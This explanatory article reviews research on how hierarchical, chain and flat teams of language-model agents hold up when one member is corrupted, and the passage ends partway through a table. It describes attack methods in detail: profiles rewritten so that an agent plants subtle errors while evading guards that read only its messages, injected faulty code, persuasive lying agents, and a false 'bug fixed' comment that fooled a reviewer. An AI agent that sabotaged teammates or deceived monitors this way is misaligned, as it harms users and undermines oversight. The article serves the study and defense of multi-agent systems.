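# How Hierarchical, Chain and Flat Teams of Language-Model Agents Withstand a Corrupted Member

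## What are the three arrangements, and what is a corrupted member?

A language-model agent is a large language model with a role, a set of instructions and sometimes tools, such as code execution or web search. Developers combine several agents into a team, or multi-agent system, when a task seems too large or too varied for one. The agents cooperate by exchanging messages, mostly in ordinary prose, and each reads the messages sent to it before writing its own. If one agent sends something false, the others may catch it, ignore it or build on it, depending partly on which agents can message each other. Since at least 2024, researchers have studied this by deliberately corrupting one member of a team and measuring the damage, but their published rankings of the arrangements conflict.

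### One team, arranged three ways

Suppose a team of three agents has to write a short program that reads a list of deposits and withdrawals and reports whether the account balance ever falls below zero. The exercise comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems.

In a hierarchical arrangement, one agent is the orchestrator. It receives the task, requests a program from a coder and test cases from a tester, reads what they send back, and then either requests changes or delivers the program. The coder and the tester are its workers. If the workers can send messages only to the orchestrator, the pattern is a star, with the orchestrator as the hub and the workers as leaves.

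In a chain, work passes from one agent to the next in a fixed order and never goes back to an earlier agent. An analyst turns the task into a specification, a coder writes the program from it, and a tester checks the program, corrects it if necessary and delivers it.

In a flat arrangement, no agent is in charge. All three agents might write a program, read one another's versions, revise their own and, after a few rounds, settle on the version that most of them support. The pattern is called a complete graph if every agent can message every other, and a mesh if some links are missing.

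Working software exists for all three arrangements, although the flat examples keep some central control. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agent teams, supports hierarchies and chains, and Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced in July that both patterns are stable. The hierarchical pattern, "magentic", has a manager agent that plans the work, assigns it to specialists, checks progress after each round and writes the final answer. The chain pattern is called "sequential". The framework also offers a "group chat", but according to Microsoft's *Understand agent orchestration* a chat manager chooses who speaks next, so the participants are not quite peers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is closer to a flat team. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes teammates that message each other directly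 and pick up work from a shared list. One session still acts as team lead and combines the results, and the feature is experimental and off by default.

### What the graph leaves open

Researchers usually describe such a team as a directed graph $G = (V, E)$. $V$ is the set of agents, and $E$ is a set of ordered pairs: if $(u, v)$ is in $E$, agent $u$ may send messages to agent $v$. The graph is the team's topology. With O for the orchestrator, A for the analyst, C for the coder and T for the tester, the example gives:

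- star: $E = \{(O,C), (C,O), (O,T), (T,O)\}$
- chain: $E = \{(A,C), (C,T)\}$
- complete graph: all six ordered pairs of the three agents

A topology specifies only which communications are possible (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026, *MESA*). *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of agent teams, treats topology as one of eight dimensions of a team's design. Others include how the team combines its members' contributions, where it keeps shared information, and which members have authority to use tools or delegate.

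A graph does not show which agent gives the final answer, so *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists authority over the answer as a separate part of a team's specification: either one agent holds it, or the team applies a rule such as a vote. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a team by a graph, a schedule of who acts in which round, and an aggregation rule. In its experiments, the hub of the star and the last agent of the chain decide alone, while the mesh and the complete graph take a majority vote. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) instead applies the same plurality vote to every topology, so its hub's answer is pooled with the workers' answers. In the programming team, two honest workers can outvote a corrupted orchestrator if all three have equal votes, but they cannot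 overrule it if it alone decides the final answer.

An arrow from the coder to the tester also does not show whether the tester reads the program alone or the program together with the analyst's specification and the original task. A tester who has only the program can check that it runs, but needs the task to check that it does the right thing. In the chain that Chataigner and colleagues built, every agent has the original task and sees the decision and reasoning of its immediate predecessor. In the sequential arrangement of *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, each agent sees the answers of everyone before it, so earlier answers can reach a late agent without passing through a corrupted one. Agents also may or may not know that there are messages they cannot see. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), a study of coordination games with four players, has two versions of its restricted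 topologies. In the explicit version, the prompt for an outer agent of the star states that the agent can see only the hub's message and includes an instruction to consider what the unseen players might have said. In the silent version, the agent receives fewer messages without being told so, and the prompt omits the number of players.

Studies also differ in the order in which agents speak. In the star used by Chataigner and colleagues, the hub speaks first, the leaves respond, and the hub decides. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, the leaves answer independently and the hub reads their answers afterwards. A corrupted hub can sway the leaves before they form their own views if it speaks first, but cannot influence them if it speaks last. The number of rounds also varies widely. Chataigner and colleagues give their complete graph three rounds. In *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang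 and colleagues, 2024), every agent answers once, then spends ten rounds rereading its neighbours' answers and responding again. The distributed teams in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) stop when all agents agree or when they reach a round limit. Extra rounds give honest agents more chances to correct a mistake, but also give a persistent liar more chances to persuade them.

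The names of the arrangements are also unreliable. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, call one of their workflows "Flat", but it is a chain of planner, worker, verifier and decision-maker with an extra link directly from the worker to the decision-maker, and it involves no debate among peers. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, formally define a hierarchical team as a tree whose top agent receives no messages from the others. Yet one of the hierarchical systems they test is a debate in which a judge receives arguments from two debaters and gives the final answer.

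### How experimenters corrupt a member

A corrupted member is an agent whose output is wrong or hostile, whatever the cause. Experimenters have four main ways to corrupt an agent, such as the coder in the example, and these methods do not all test the same thing.

Experimenters can corrupt an agent by rewriting its instructions. Huang and colleagues automate this with AutoTransform, which uses a language model to identify the agent's task from its profile and list ways to introduce errors that the other agents are unlikely to notice. The model then rewrites the profile so that the agent keeps its normal function while making those errors. A coder rewritten this way still writes programs, but it might test whether a balance is below one instead of below zero. Yu and colleagues instruct the attacker to give a wrong answer, supply reasoning for it and try to persuade any neighbour that disagrees.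 An agent corrupted through its instructions can defend its error in conversation, but the experimenter cannot guarantee how many errors it will make, or of what kind.

Altering an agent's messages gives the experimenter tighter control and leaves the agent itself honest. In AutoInject, the companion method of Huang and colleagues, a separate model intercepts the coder's messages and replaces some of the text with faulty text. $P_m$ is the probability that a given message contains errors, and $P_e$ is the share of its lines or sentences that the method spoils. The defaults are 1.0 and 0.2, so a ten-line program would always arrive with two bad lines. The experimenter can also choose between syntactic errors, which a compiler may catch, and semantic errors, where the program runs but does the wrong thing. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) uses a blunter alteration in a coordination game. After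 the agent decides, the simulation flips the action that the other players see, and another call to the same model writes a plausible justification for the flipped action.

Chataigner and colleagues go further and replace the agent's whole answer with a fixed one. Their agents make yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The fixed answer is always yes for men and no for women, with a sexist justification attached. Since the text is the same whichever model runs the team, differences in the outcome cannot come from some models being better at inventing false answers. In any later round the agent answers normally again, with the fixed answer still in its history.

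Finally, a message can fail to arrive, or arrive late or incomplete. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that delays, drops or shortens messages between agents. Zhou and colleagues add stale messages, which repeat old content, and messages whose meaning has changed in transit. A missing program is easy to notice, but one that reaches the tester without its last few lines may still look complete, and the tester may test it as usual.

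### Honest faults and adversaries

Lost messages are usually honest faults, meaning that nobody intends them and they do not get worse in response to repairs. An adversary wants a particular outcome and may change its behavior to get it. The method of corruption does not neatly determine whether a corrupted member behaves like a fault or an adversary. The fixed answers used by Chataigner and colleagues are hostile in content but, like a fault, cannot respond to an objection. The attacker used by Yu and colleagues does respond, but it cannot choose its place in the team.

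An adversary's knowledge therefore matters as much as its abilities. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, assume an attacker who can prompt one or more agents to be authoritative, persuasive and stubborn. This attacker knows the team's goal and at least part of its communication protocol, but not the topology or the other agents' instructions, and it may speak only when its turn comes. Li and colleagues assume a better-informed attacker, who knows the topology, the roles and the kinds of task. In the adaptive version, it can also estimate which channels matter most or where the defenders have placed their monitors. It can therefore choose an effective place to attack, which the attacker of Abedini and colleagues could find only by luck.

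Position also matters in how Yang and colleagues classify attackers. They distinguish adversaries who are outside the team, act as its users, control a member, or control shared infrastructure, which includes the coordinator. A corrupted coder and a corrupted orchestrator are therefore different classes of threat under their scheme, even if the experimenter corrupted both with the same prompt.

### Measuring the damage

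Four measures recur in this literature, and they can differ widely, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the intact team solves 70 of 100 programming exercises, and the same team with a corrupted coder solves 60. Twenty-five exercises went from solved to unsolved, and 15 went from unsolved to solved, perhaps because an obvious error made the tester check the whole program more carefully.

The performance drop is the intact team's score minus the score of the team with the corrupted member, here 10 points. Huang and colleagues use this measure. It matches what an owner of the system would notice, but the 15 repairs cancel most of the 25 failures. It also depends on the starting level, since a team that solves only eight exercises cannot lose more than eight. Zhou and colleagues get around both problems by counting only trials in which the matched intact run succeeded:

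$$L_{\text{clean}} = \frac{\text{trials where the faulted run fails and the intact run succeeds}}{\text{faulted trials whose intact run succeeds}}$$

In the example this is 25 out of 70, or about 36%. The repairs have now dropped out of sight altogether.

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the corruption produces the outcome the attacker wants, so it depends on how that outcome is defined. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful when the team's output is wrong and would have been right without the attack. By this definition, there are 25 successes, which is 25% of all the exercises or 36% of those the intact team solved. If the attacker wanted one specific flaw in the program and only five of the failures contain it, the rate falls to 5% of all the exercises. Abedini and colleagues also count an attack as successful when a majority of the agents adopt the attacker's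 opinion, which is not the same as changing the team's output if the hub alone decides. Yang and colleagues warn against comparing or ranking these rates across studies unless the definitions match.

Chataigner and colleagues prefer to count the share of decisions changed. If $R(x)$ is the team's decision on case $x$ without the corruption and $\tilde{R}(x)$ the decision with it, the measure over a set of cases $X$ is

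$$\frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \delta\big(R(x), \tilde{R}(x)\big)$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree. Treating solved or unsolved as the decision, the example gives 40%, four times what the performance drop suggests. The weakness here is that the count ignores direction, so repairs and failures look alike. It also picks up plain randomness, because a language model may answer differently on a second run with no corruption at all. Chataigner and colleagues deal with this by comparing pairs of uncorrupted runs as a reference, and they separately record whether the changes move towards the planted answer or away from it.

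Yu and colleagues do not score a team answer. They take the accuracy of each honest agent after a given round and average it:

$$\frac{1}{|V_{\text{honest}}|} \sum_{i \in V_{\text{honest}}} \frac{\text{questions agent } i \text{ answers correctly}}{\text{all questions}}$$

Averaging accuracy over the honest agents works well for tracking how far a falsehood spreads, but it gives each of them the same weight, and a real team may not. For example, if a team of six has one corrupted member, four honest agents who are always right and a fifth who is always wrong, the honest agents' mean accuracy is 80%. The team would get every question right if it used a majority vote, but every question wrong if the fifth honest agent delivered its answer.

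## Which arrangement loses least when one worker goes wrong?

Hierarchical teams lost least in the first direct comparison of the three arrangements, which Huang and colleagues posted in 2024 and published in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They corrupted one agent in each of six existing systems and measured the drop in performance. On average, the hierarchical systems lost 5.5 points out of 100, the flat ones lost 10.5, and the chains, which they call linear, lost 23.7. Huang and colleagues recommend building teams hierarchically.

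The teams ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, OpenAI models that are now several generations old, so the sizes of the drops are mainly of historical interest. The ranking of the arrangements may hold for longer if it comes from the arrangements themselves rather than from the particular systems used to represent them.

### Six systems, with one bad worker in each

Huang and colleagues tested two published frameworks for each arrangement, keeping each framework's original roles, rather than rearranging one team in three ways.

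| Arrangement | System | Agents | Tasks | Corrupted agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | MetaGPT | 5 | all four | code engineer | test engineer |
| Chain | Self-collaboration | 3 | code only | coder | tester |
| Flat | Camel | 2 | all four | Assistant | User |
| Flat | SPP | 2 to 5 | code only | programmer | AI Assistant |
| Hierarchical | MAD | 3 | all four | debater | judge |
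| Hierarchical | AgentVerse | 4 | all four | solver | critic |

MetaGPT imitates a software company whose staff follow standard procedures. Self-collaboration has an analyst, a coder and a tester, like the chain in the account-balance example. In Camel, a User agent gives instructions one at a time and an Assistant carries them out. In SPP (Solo Performance Prompting), a single model plays several experts. In MAD (Multi-Agent Debate), two debaters argue and a judge decides the answer. AgentVerse recruits experts for the task, and a critic checks their solution.

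The programming task was HumanEval. The other tasks were 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous Chinese sentences to translate into English, and 80 pairs of chatbot responses from which the team had to pick the one a human had judged better. Translations were scored with an automatic quality metric, and the other tasks were scored by accuracy. Only one agent was faulty at a time, and its teammates were not told.

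### How the errors got in

AutoTransform rewrites an agent's profile by prompting GPT-3.5. The prompt includes a request for specific examples of errors and a warning that guards read everything the agent writes but never look at its profile. The rewritten profile can therefore describe the sabotage openly, but the agent's messages have to look normal.

AutoInject instead corrupts the agent's messages, also using GPT-3.5 to write the errors. At the default rates ($P_m = 1.0$ and $P_e = 0.2$), every message has errors in a fifth of its lines, and in programs the errors are semantic. Huang and colleagues sorted 80 of these bugs by type. The most common were range errors (23), such as starting a loop at the wrong number, and wrong calculations (20).

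GPT-3.5 agents with a corrupted profile were rather poor at sabotage. As a conversation grew longer, they tended to lose track of their instructions and make the corrections their teammates asked for. Sometimes they produced no error at all, because the error had to be subtle. GPT-4o followed the corrupted profile more closely, and with that model AutoTransform did more damage than AutoInject in all three arrangements.

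### How much each arrangement lost

The intact teams started almost level. On GPT-3.5 the three arrangements averaged between 53.0 and 55.6 points across their tasks, and on GPT-4o between 67.2 and 67.8. These are the drops in points:

| Model and method | Hierarchical | Flat | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, AutoTransform | 6.4 | 10.4 | 17.4 |
| GPT-3.5, AutoInject | 4.9 | 14.1 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o, AutoTransform | 7.0 | 10.6 | 37.1 |
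| GPT-4o, AutoInject | 3.8 | 7.0 | 23.0 |
| Mean | 5.5 | 10.5 | 23.7 |

The order is the same in every row, which is the strongest evidence for the ranking. The gap between flat teams and chains varies more. It is about 3 points for GPT-3.5 with AutoInject but more than 26 for GPT-4o with AutoTransform, and that last case considerably raises the chains' mean.

The paper's conclusion gives the hierarchical drops as 12.1% and 9.2%, which seems to contradict the 5.5. Both sets of figures are correct, but they measure different things. The percentages cover GPT-3.5 only and express the loss as a share of the intact score:

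$$\frac{53.00 - 46.57}{53.00} = 12.1\% \qquad \frac{53.00 - 48.12}{53.00} = 9.2\%$$

The 5.5 is the mean of the four drops in the hierarchical column, measured in points. For GPT-3.5 with AutoInject, flat teams lose 26.0% of their intact score and chains lose 31.2%. The hierarchical 9.2 is also a percentage of the intact score, while the chains' 23.7 is in points, so the two can't be compared directly.

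Code scores fell most, by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 for maths, 5.4 for text evaluation and 4.7 for translation. A single wrong line can make a program fail its tests, whereas a clumsy phrase takes only a little off a translation's score. Scores by task in an appendix table imply smaller losses of about 14 points for code, 8 for maths, 2 for translation and less than 1 for text evaluation. The larger figures are more likely to be right because they and the drops by arrangement both average about 12 points over the 18 combinations of system and task.

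The mix of tasks also favors the hierarchical systems. Self-collaboration and SPP ran only the programming task, so programming accounts for two of the five results in both the chain and flat averages, but only two of the eight in the hierarchical average. If each task counts equally, the drops for GPT-3.5 with AutoInject become 4.9 for hierarchical teams, 9.7 for flat teams and 14.4 for chains. The order stays the same, but the hierarchical teams' lead over flat teams shrinks by about half.

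### Is it the judge that helps?

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical team's result to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the same answer from agents doing the same subtask. If one version is wrong, another may be right. Flat teams and chains have no leader to pick the best version, and a chain also has no way to send work back.

This fits MAD well. When one debater is corrupted, the judge still has the honest debater's program for comparison. It fits AgentVerse less well, at least in maths, where the critic's prompt presents a single solution to check. The programming scores for each system, all from GPT-3.5 teams with AutoInject corrupting every message, show how different the two hierarchical systems are:

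| System | Intact | Semantic errors, 20% of lines | Semantic errors, 60% of lines | Syntactic errors, 20% of lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT (chain) | 50.0 | 26.8 | 6.7 | 29.3 |
| Self-collaboration (chain) | 76.2 | 40.9 | 18.3 | 75.6 |
| Camel (flat) | 62.2 | 29.3 | 10.4 | 42.7 |
| SPP (flat) | 65.2 | 34.8 | 15.9 | 28.7 |
| MAD (hierarchical) | 62.2 | 53.7 | 47.4 | 67.1 |
| AgentVerse (hierarchical) | 72.6 | 49.4 | 37.8 | 43.3 |

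At the default error rate, MAD lost 8.5 points. AgentVerse and MetaGPT each lost 23.2 points, but AgentVerse started higher and so lost a smaller share of its score (32% against 46%). The chains did no worse than the flat teams. Both chains lost 46% of their intact score, while the flat teams, SPP and Camel, lost 47% and 53%.

The evidence for the hierarchical arrangement is stronger when corruption is heavier. With 60% of the lines spoiled, MAD scored 47.4 and AgentVerse 37.8, while the other four systems all scored below 19. So AgentVerse's critic seems to help when there are many errors, even without a second version to compare.

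Syntactic errors produce a very different ranking. Self-collaboration, the chain that lost most to semantic errors, lost less than a point to syntactic ones because it runs its programs through a compiler. AgentVerse, a hierarchy with a critic, lost 29 points, so the chain's compiler protected better against these errors than the hierarchy's critic. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, a later test of chains on HumanEval, also found that a light correction stage at the end repaired the damage.

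A team's performance depends on both how often an agent errs and how badly. When AutoInject corrupted a fifth of the lines in a fifth of the messages, the six systems averaged 60.6 on code. Tripling the share of bad lines lowered the average to 53.8, while tripling the share of bad messages instead lowered it to 47.5. Very bad messages are easier to notice. When only a fifth of the messages were bad, MetaGPT, Self-collaboration and MAD even scored slightly higher with 60% of the lines corrupted than with 40%. When every message was bad, more errors per message always lowered scores.

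A judge can also be fooled. Huang and colleagues describe a case from the same account-balance exercise as the example above. The program returned "false" when the balance fell below zero, and another agent spotted the bug. The same faulty line then reappeared with a comment saying the bug had been fixed, and the other agent approved it. Such comments could mislead all six systems, including the two hierarchical ones. Seeing two programs helps a judge only if it reads the code as carefully as the comments.

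*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), which introduced MAD, warns that a model might not judge fairly when the agents run on different models. The comparison of arrangements did not test this, because every agent in a team ran on the same model.

### When errors raised the score

Huang and colleagues list 11 combinations of task, system, model and method in which a team did better with a corrupted member than without one. Six involve MAD, two AgentVerse and three Camel, and none involves a chain. The largest gain, about 12%, came from MAD on text evaluation with GPT-3.5.

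They offer two explanations. The first is double-checking. An obvious error makes a teammate ask for a correction, and the correction also fixes earlier mistakes. In one Camel conversation, the Assistant's program for Fibonacci numbers already returned the wrong value for the first number when AutoInject added another bad line. The User complained only about the added line, but the Assistant's next version fixed both. The second explanation is that in debates, two debaters running on the same model can keep repeating themselves without making progress, and a large error may interrupt the repetition.

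The gains make the hierarchical average overstate how well the systems stop errors. For GPT-3.5 with AutoInject, that average combines eight results, three of which are gains. The two programming results account for about 32 of the 39 points lost in total, so the other six lost little more than a point each on average. That small loss partly reflects real resistance to errors and partly reflects gains on some tasks cancelling losses on others. A gain may only mean that the debate was already working badly before an agent was corrupted. The scores are also coarse, since one arithmetic question is worth 2 points and one text evaluation 1.25.

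In Camel with AutoInject, conversations that ended in a working program averaged 8.9 rounds, while those that ended in a failing one averaged 11.6. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that extra rounds do not make a team more resilient. But hard exercises probably take longer and fail more often, so the averages cannot show how extra rounds would affect the outcome of a given exercise.

### Repairing the weaker arrangements

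Huang and colleagues also tried two ways to repair one chain and one flat team. The Challenger adds to each agent's profile a warning that a malicious colleague is taking part and an instruction to mark the message it has received as safe or unsafe before starting work. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message, reads it alongside the conversation so far, and rewrites it if it seems to contain deliberate errors.

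An earlier version of the paper, *The Resilience of Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), gives the programming scores on GPT-3.5. AutoTransform cut Self-collaboration's score from 76.2 to 43.3. The Challenger alone raised it to 70.7, the Inspector alone to 74.4, and both together to 75.0, which recovers 96.4% of the loss. Against AutoInject, using both raised the score from 40.9 to 73.8. That left the chain 2.4 points below its intact score, a smaller loss than MAD's 8.5 points from the same kind of attack, but MAD had neither addition because they were tested only on the two weaker arrangements.

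Camel recovered much less. With both repairs, its score rose from 32.5 to 48.7 after AutoTransform and from 29.3 to 48.6 after AutoInject. It scored 62.2 with no corrupted agent, so it regained a little over half of what it had lost. Its small size may be one reason, since corrupting the Assistant leaves only the User to challenge mistakes.

Neither repair lowered accuracy by more than 1.6 points when used on intact teams. But the repairs also gave the agents a warning that agents in the main runs never had, so some of the recovery may come from the warning and not from the extra check.

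### What the labels cover

Huang and colleagues write the hierarchical arrangement as $A \rightarrow (B \leftrightarrow C)$, where $A$ sends messages to two agents who also talk to each other. This does not match their explanation of the result, because $A$ is supposed to compare versions of the answer but no arrow leads back to it. MAD is better drawn with arrows from both debaters to the judge. This also matches their summary for lay readers, which describes a hierarchy as one "boss" overseeing peers.

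The flat systems aren't purely flat either. *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced SPP, in which a single model plays a leader called AI Assistant, who proposes a solution, consults the other characters and revises it. This resembles an orchestrator with advisers. Camel has only two agents. One of them, the User, gives the orders and could be considered an orchestrator with a single worker.

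In Camel, the User is listed as the final agent, but the programming prompt requires the Assistant to copy out its finished code unchanged once the User declares the task done. The Assistant is the corrupted agent, so a corrupted agent writes the final output in Camel, while an honest one writes it in MAD and AgentVerse. Some of the difference between flat and hierarchical teams may come from who writes the final output rather than from who can message whom.

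Even MetaGPT may not be a strict chain. The engineer's prompt has a place for an evaluation of earlier results, and the reviewer returns a verdict with a list of fixes, which looks more like a loop than a chain.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the frameworks' prompts and code may account for some of the gaps, and they hope that using two frameworks per arrangement partly averages this out. Two is very few for that, particularly when MAD and AgentVerse differ by almost 15 points on the same task. The results support the fairly narrow claim that these two systems, with an honest judge or critic at the end, withstood a bad worker better than these four others did.

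### When the bad agent gives the orders

In their main runs, Huang and colleagues corrupted a debater or a solver, never the judge or the critic. To find out whether rank matters, they ran a small side test on Camel and MetaGPT, comparing the effect of corrupting an agent that hands out work with that of corrupting one that carries it out. On the programming task, Camel scored 25.3 with a corrupted User and 29.3 with a corrupted Assistant. MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a corrupted product manager and 26.8 with a corrupted coder. In both systems, corrupting the higher-ranked agent did more harm. They attribute Camel's result to the Assistant's role of following instructions, which makes harmful ones hard for it to recognize.

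The gaps are small, about seven exercises out of 164 in Camel and eight in MetaGPT. The baseline is also doubtful, because the test is supposed to use AutoTransform throughout, but the scores for the Assistant and the coder are identical to those from the AutoInject runs. *The Resilience of Multi-Agent Collaboration* gives 32.5 for Camel's Assistant under AutoTransform. If that is the right comparison, the gap in Camel is 7.2 points instead of 4.0, which would strengthen the finding.

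The study classes neither system as hierarchical, but the result still qualifies the advice to prefer hierarchies, because an orchestrator also hands out work. The 5.5-point drop measures how well a hierarchy withstands a bad worker when the agent at the top is honest. If the judge in MAD were corrupted, it could reject a correct program from an honest debater, and no other agent could overrule it.

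## Why did another experiment find the chain safest and the star worst?

Chains came last in the comparison by Huang and colleagues but first in NetSafe, an experiment by Yu and colleagues (posted in October 2024 and published in revised form at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2025). In NetSafe, one lying agent argues with five honest ones over several rounds. On simple factual questions, the honest agents stayed most accurate in a chain and least accurate in a star, the arrangement closest to a hierarchy. Yu and colleagues conclude that teams with fewer links are safer.

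The two results conflict much less once we know which graphs Yu and colleagues compared, where they put the liar and what they scored. We can work out the graphs and the liar's position from their graph statistics.

### Six agents, one of them lying

All six agents run on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the scores themselves are now history. After answering alone once, each agent revises its response using its own last one and its neighbours' latest answers and reasoning. If $Q$ is the question, $M$ the language model and $R_i^{(t)}$ the response of agent $i$ in round $t$, an honest agent's update is

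$$R_i^{(t)} = M\Big(Q,\; R_i^{(t-1)},\; \{R_j^{(t-1)} : (j,i) \in E\}\Big)$$

All agents update at the same time, so a false claim can travel only one link per round. The results cover ten turns, counting the independent answer as the first.

With each question, the attacker receives a wrong answer that it must defend as its own view. The honest agents are told to change their answer if another agent's reasoning seems valid and otherwise to keep it. No agent assigns work, judges the others or delivers a team answer. The score is the mean accuracy of the five honest agents.

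The three sets of questions are Fact, with 153 statements to mark true or false; CSQA, with 127 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge; and GSMath, with 113 school maths problems. GPT-4o wrote the Fact statements from a prompt that asked only for true ones, so on Fact the attacker had to argue that true statements were false.

The table gives each topology's accuracy after the last turn and, in brackets, its score without an attacker. A cycle is a chain whose two ends are joined, and in a binary tree each agent has at most two others directly below it.

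| Topology | Fact | CSQA | GSMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 84.2 (93.7) | 65.4 (65.8) | 83.7 (87.6) |
| Complete graph | 80.4 (93.5) | 58.3 (63.8) | 85.8 (89.4) |
| Cycle | 78.2 (91.8) | 61.4 (64.3) | 83.9 (88.8) |
| Binary tree | 75.0 (92.6) | 57.5 (62.9) | 83.0 (87.6) |
| Star | 66.8 (92.9) | 53.5 (66.7) | 84.8 (89.4) |

On Fact, the attacker lowered the star's score by 26.1 points and the chain's by 9.5. The abstract's figure of 29.7% for the star is the drop from its first-turn score of 95.0, as a percentage of that score. On CSQA, the chain is still safest and the star worst, but the cycle moves ahead of the complete graph, and the chain loses almost nothing.

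The order is different on GSMath, with the complete graph first, the star second and the tree last. But only 2.8 points separate first from last, which is about three problems out of 113. The attacker lowered scores by 3.5 to 4.9 points in every topology, so the topology hardly mattered on maths.

Yu and colleagues publish a dialogue that suggests why Fact was the easiest set to corrupt. A team arranged as a complete graph, with two attackers, discussed the statement that, according to the first law of thermodynamics, energy cannot be created or destroyed. An attacker argued that this was false because it didn't mention that energy changes form. An honest agent had accepted the objection by the fourth turn and was still defending it at the tenth. The attacker succeeded by quibbling over wording, which is harder to do with a sum that every agent can recalculate.

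The chain may also have led partly because its accuracy takes longer to fall. On Fact, it was still falling in the last round, by 0.9 points, while the star's fell by only 0.4. Yu and colleagues repeated the Fact test with Claude 3 Haiku, an early Anthropic model that was much easier to persuade. The chain's accuracy was 61.2 after four turns and 28.6 after ten, while the star's fell from 28.3 to 9.4. The chain still came first and the star last, but by then both were doing far worse than guessing on true-or-false questions.

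### Bias and harmful content

In a second test, the attacker defended stereotypes, such as the claim that all men are terrible communicators. Honest agents running on GPT-4o-mini rejected the stereotypes at least 99.6% of the time in every topology and turn. To test harmful content, Yu and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5-Turbo and placed one honest agent in a complete graph with five jailbroken ones. An automatic filter gave the honest agent's messages a toxicity score of 0.097, compared with an average of 0.920 for the jailbroken agents. Yu and colleagues call this resistance "Aggregation Safety" and attribute it to the safety training of the individual models.

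Neither test shows much about topology, because the first left no damage to compare and the second used only one graph. The harmful-content test was also easy, since the attackers received the dangerous requests while the honest agent was asked only to take part in a discussion.

The resistance to bias did not carry over to every model either. With Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, accuracy on the stereotypes fell from 96.2 to 69.3 in the chain, from 95.1 to 72.7 in the tree and from 96.2 to 70.3 in the complete graph. The chain ended lowest of the three, but only one point below the complete graph.

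### Recovering the graphs

One of the statistics, network efficiency, measures how close together the agents are. For $n$ agents, with $d_{ij}$ the number of links on the shortest route from agent $i$ to agent $j$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{1}{d_{ij}}$$

It equals 1 when everyone is directly linked. For the chain, Yu and colleagues give 0.580. A line of six agents has five pairs at distance 1, four at distance 2, three at 3, two at 4 and one at 5. If messages travel both ways, each pair counts twice:

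$$\frac{2\left(5 + \frac{4}{2} + \frac{3}{3} + \frac{2}{4} + \frac{1}{5}\right)}{30} = \frac{17.4}{30} = 0.580$$

One-way links would remove half the routes and give a result of 0.290. The chain in NetSafe is therefore a two-way line, in which an agent can reply to the one before it. The attackers' behavior also fits two-way links. In the 2024 version, the attacker's accuracy on Fact rose by an average of 36 points in the second round across the chain, cycle and star, then settled near 50%. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the honest agents were influencing the attacker. In a one-way chain, the first agent would have received no messages, so the others could not have influenced it.

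The same calculation gives the printed values for a two-way cycle (0.667), a two-way binary tree (0.600) and a complete graph (1.000). The star is the exception. An ordinary six-agent star has five pairs at distance 1 and ten at distance 2, so its efficiency is $2(5 + 5)/30 = 0.667$, but the printed value is 0.833. Joining the five outer agents in a ring adds five direct links and gives

$$\frac{2\left(10 + \frac{5}{2}\right)}{30} = \frac{25}{30} = 0.833$$

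Other graphs with ten links could produce 0.833 as well. The second statistic, eigenvector centrality, supports the ring and also locates the attacker. An agent's eigenvector centrality is high if its neighbours' centralities are high. If $A_{ij}$ is 1 when agents $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, the centralities $x_i$ satisfy

$$\lambda x_i = \sum_j A_{ij} x_j$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A$. The values are scaled so that their squares add up to 1. For a hub with centrality $h$ and five ring agents with centrality $r$, the equations are $\lambda h = 5r$ and $\lambda r = h + 2r$. They give $\lambda = 1 + \sqrt{6} \approx 3.449$ and $r \approx 0.690h$. Scaling then gives $h = 0.544$, exactly the value printed for the star's attacker. The hub of an ordinary star would have 0.707.

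The other attackers can be located in the same way. On a line of six, the end agent has a centrality of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{7}}\,\sin\tfrac{\pi}{7} = 0.232$$

which matches the printed value, while the second agent has 0.418 and the third 0.521. In the tree, the printed 0.512 belongs to the root, not to its left child (0.602) or its right child (0.372).

The ACL version keeps all these values and adds stronger evidence about where the attacker was placed. In a separate CSQA test of attacker positions, the rows labelled first node of the chain, root of the tree and centre of the star exactly match the main CSQA results.

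A third statistic, attack path vulnerability, which Yu and colleagues devised, also fits a hub with a ring. It is the share of shortest routes that contain a link leading out from the attacker. For a corrupted hub with a ring, it is 15 out of 30, or 0.500, which matches the printed value. An ordinary star would give 0.833. The reconstruction also reproduces the printed values for the chain, tree and complete graph, but it gives 0.367 for the cycle, where the printed value is 0.400.

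### How far the lie had to travel

The reconstruction shows how differently the attacker was placed in each team:

| Topology | Attacker's place | Honest agents it reaches directly | Mean distance to honest agents | Attacker's centrality | Final accuracy on Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | end of the line | 1 | 3.0 | 0.232 | 84.2 |
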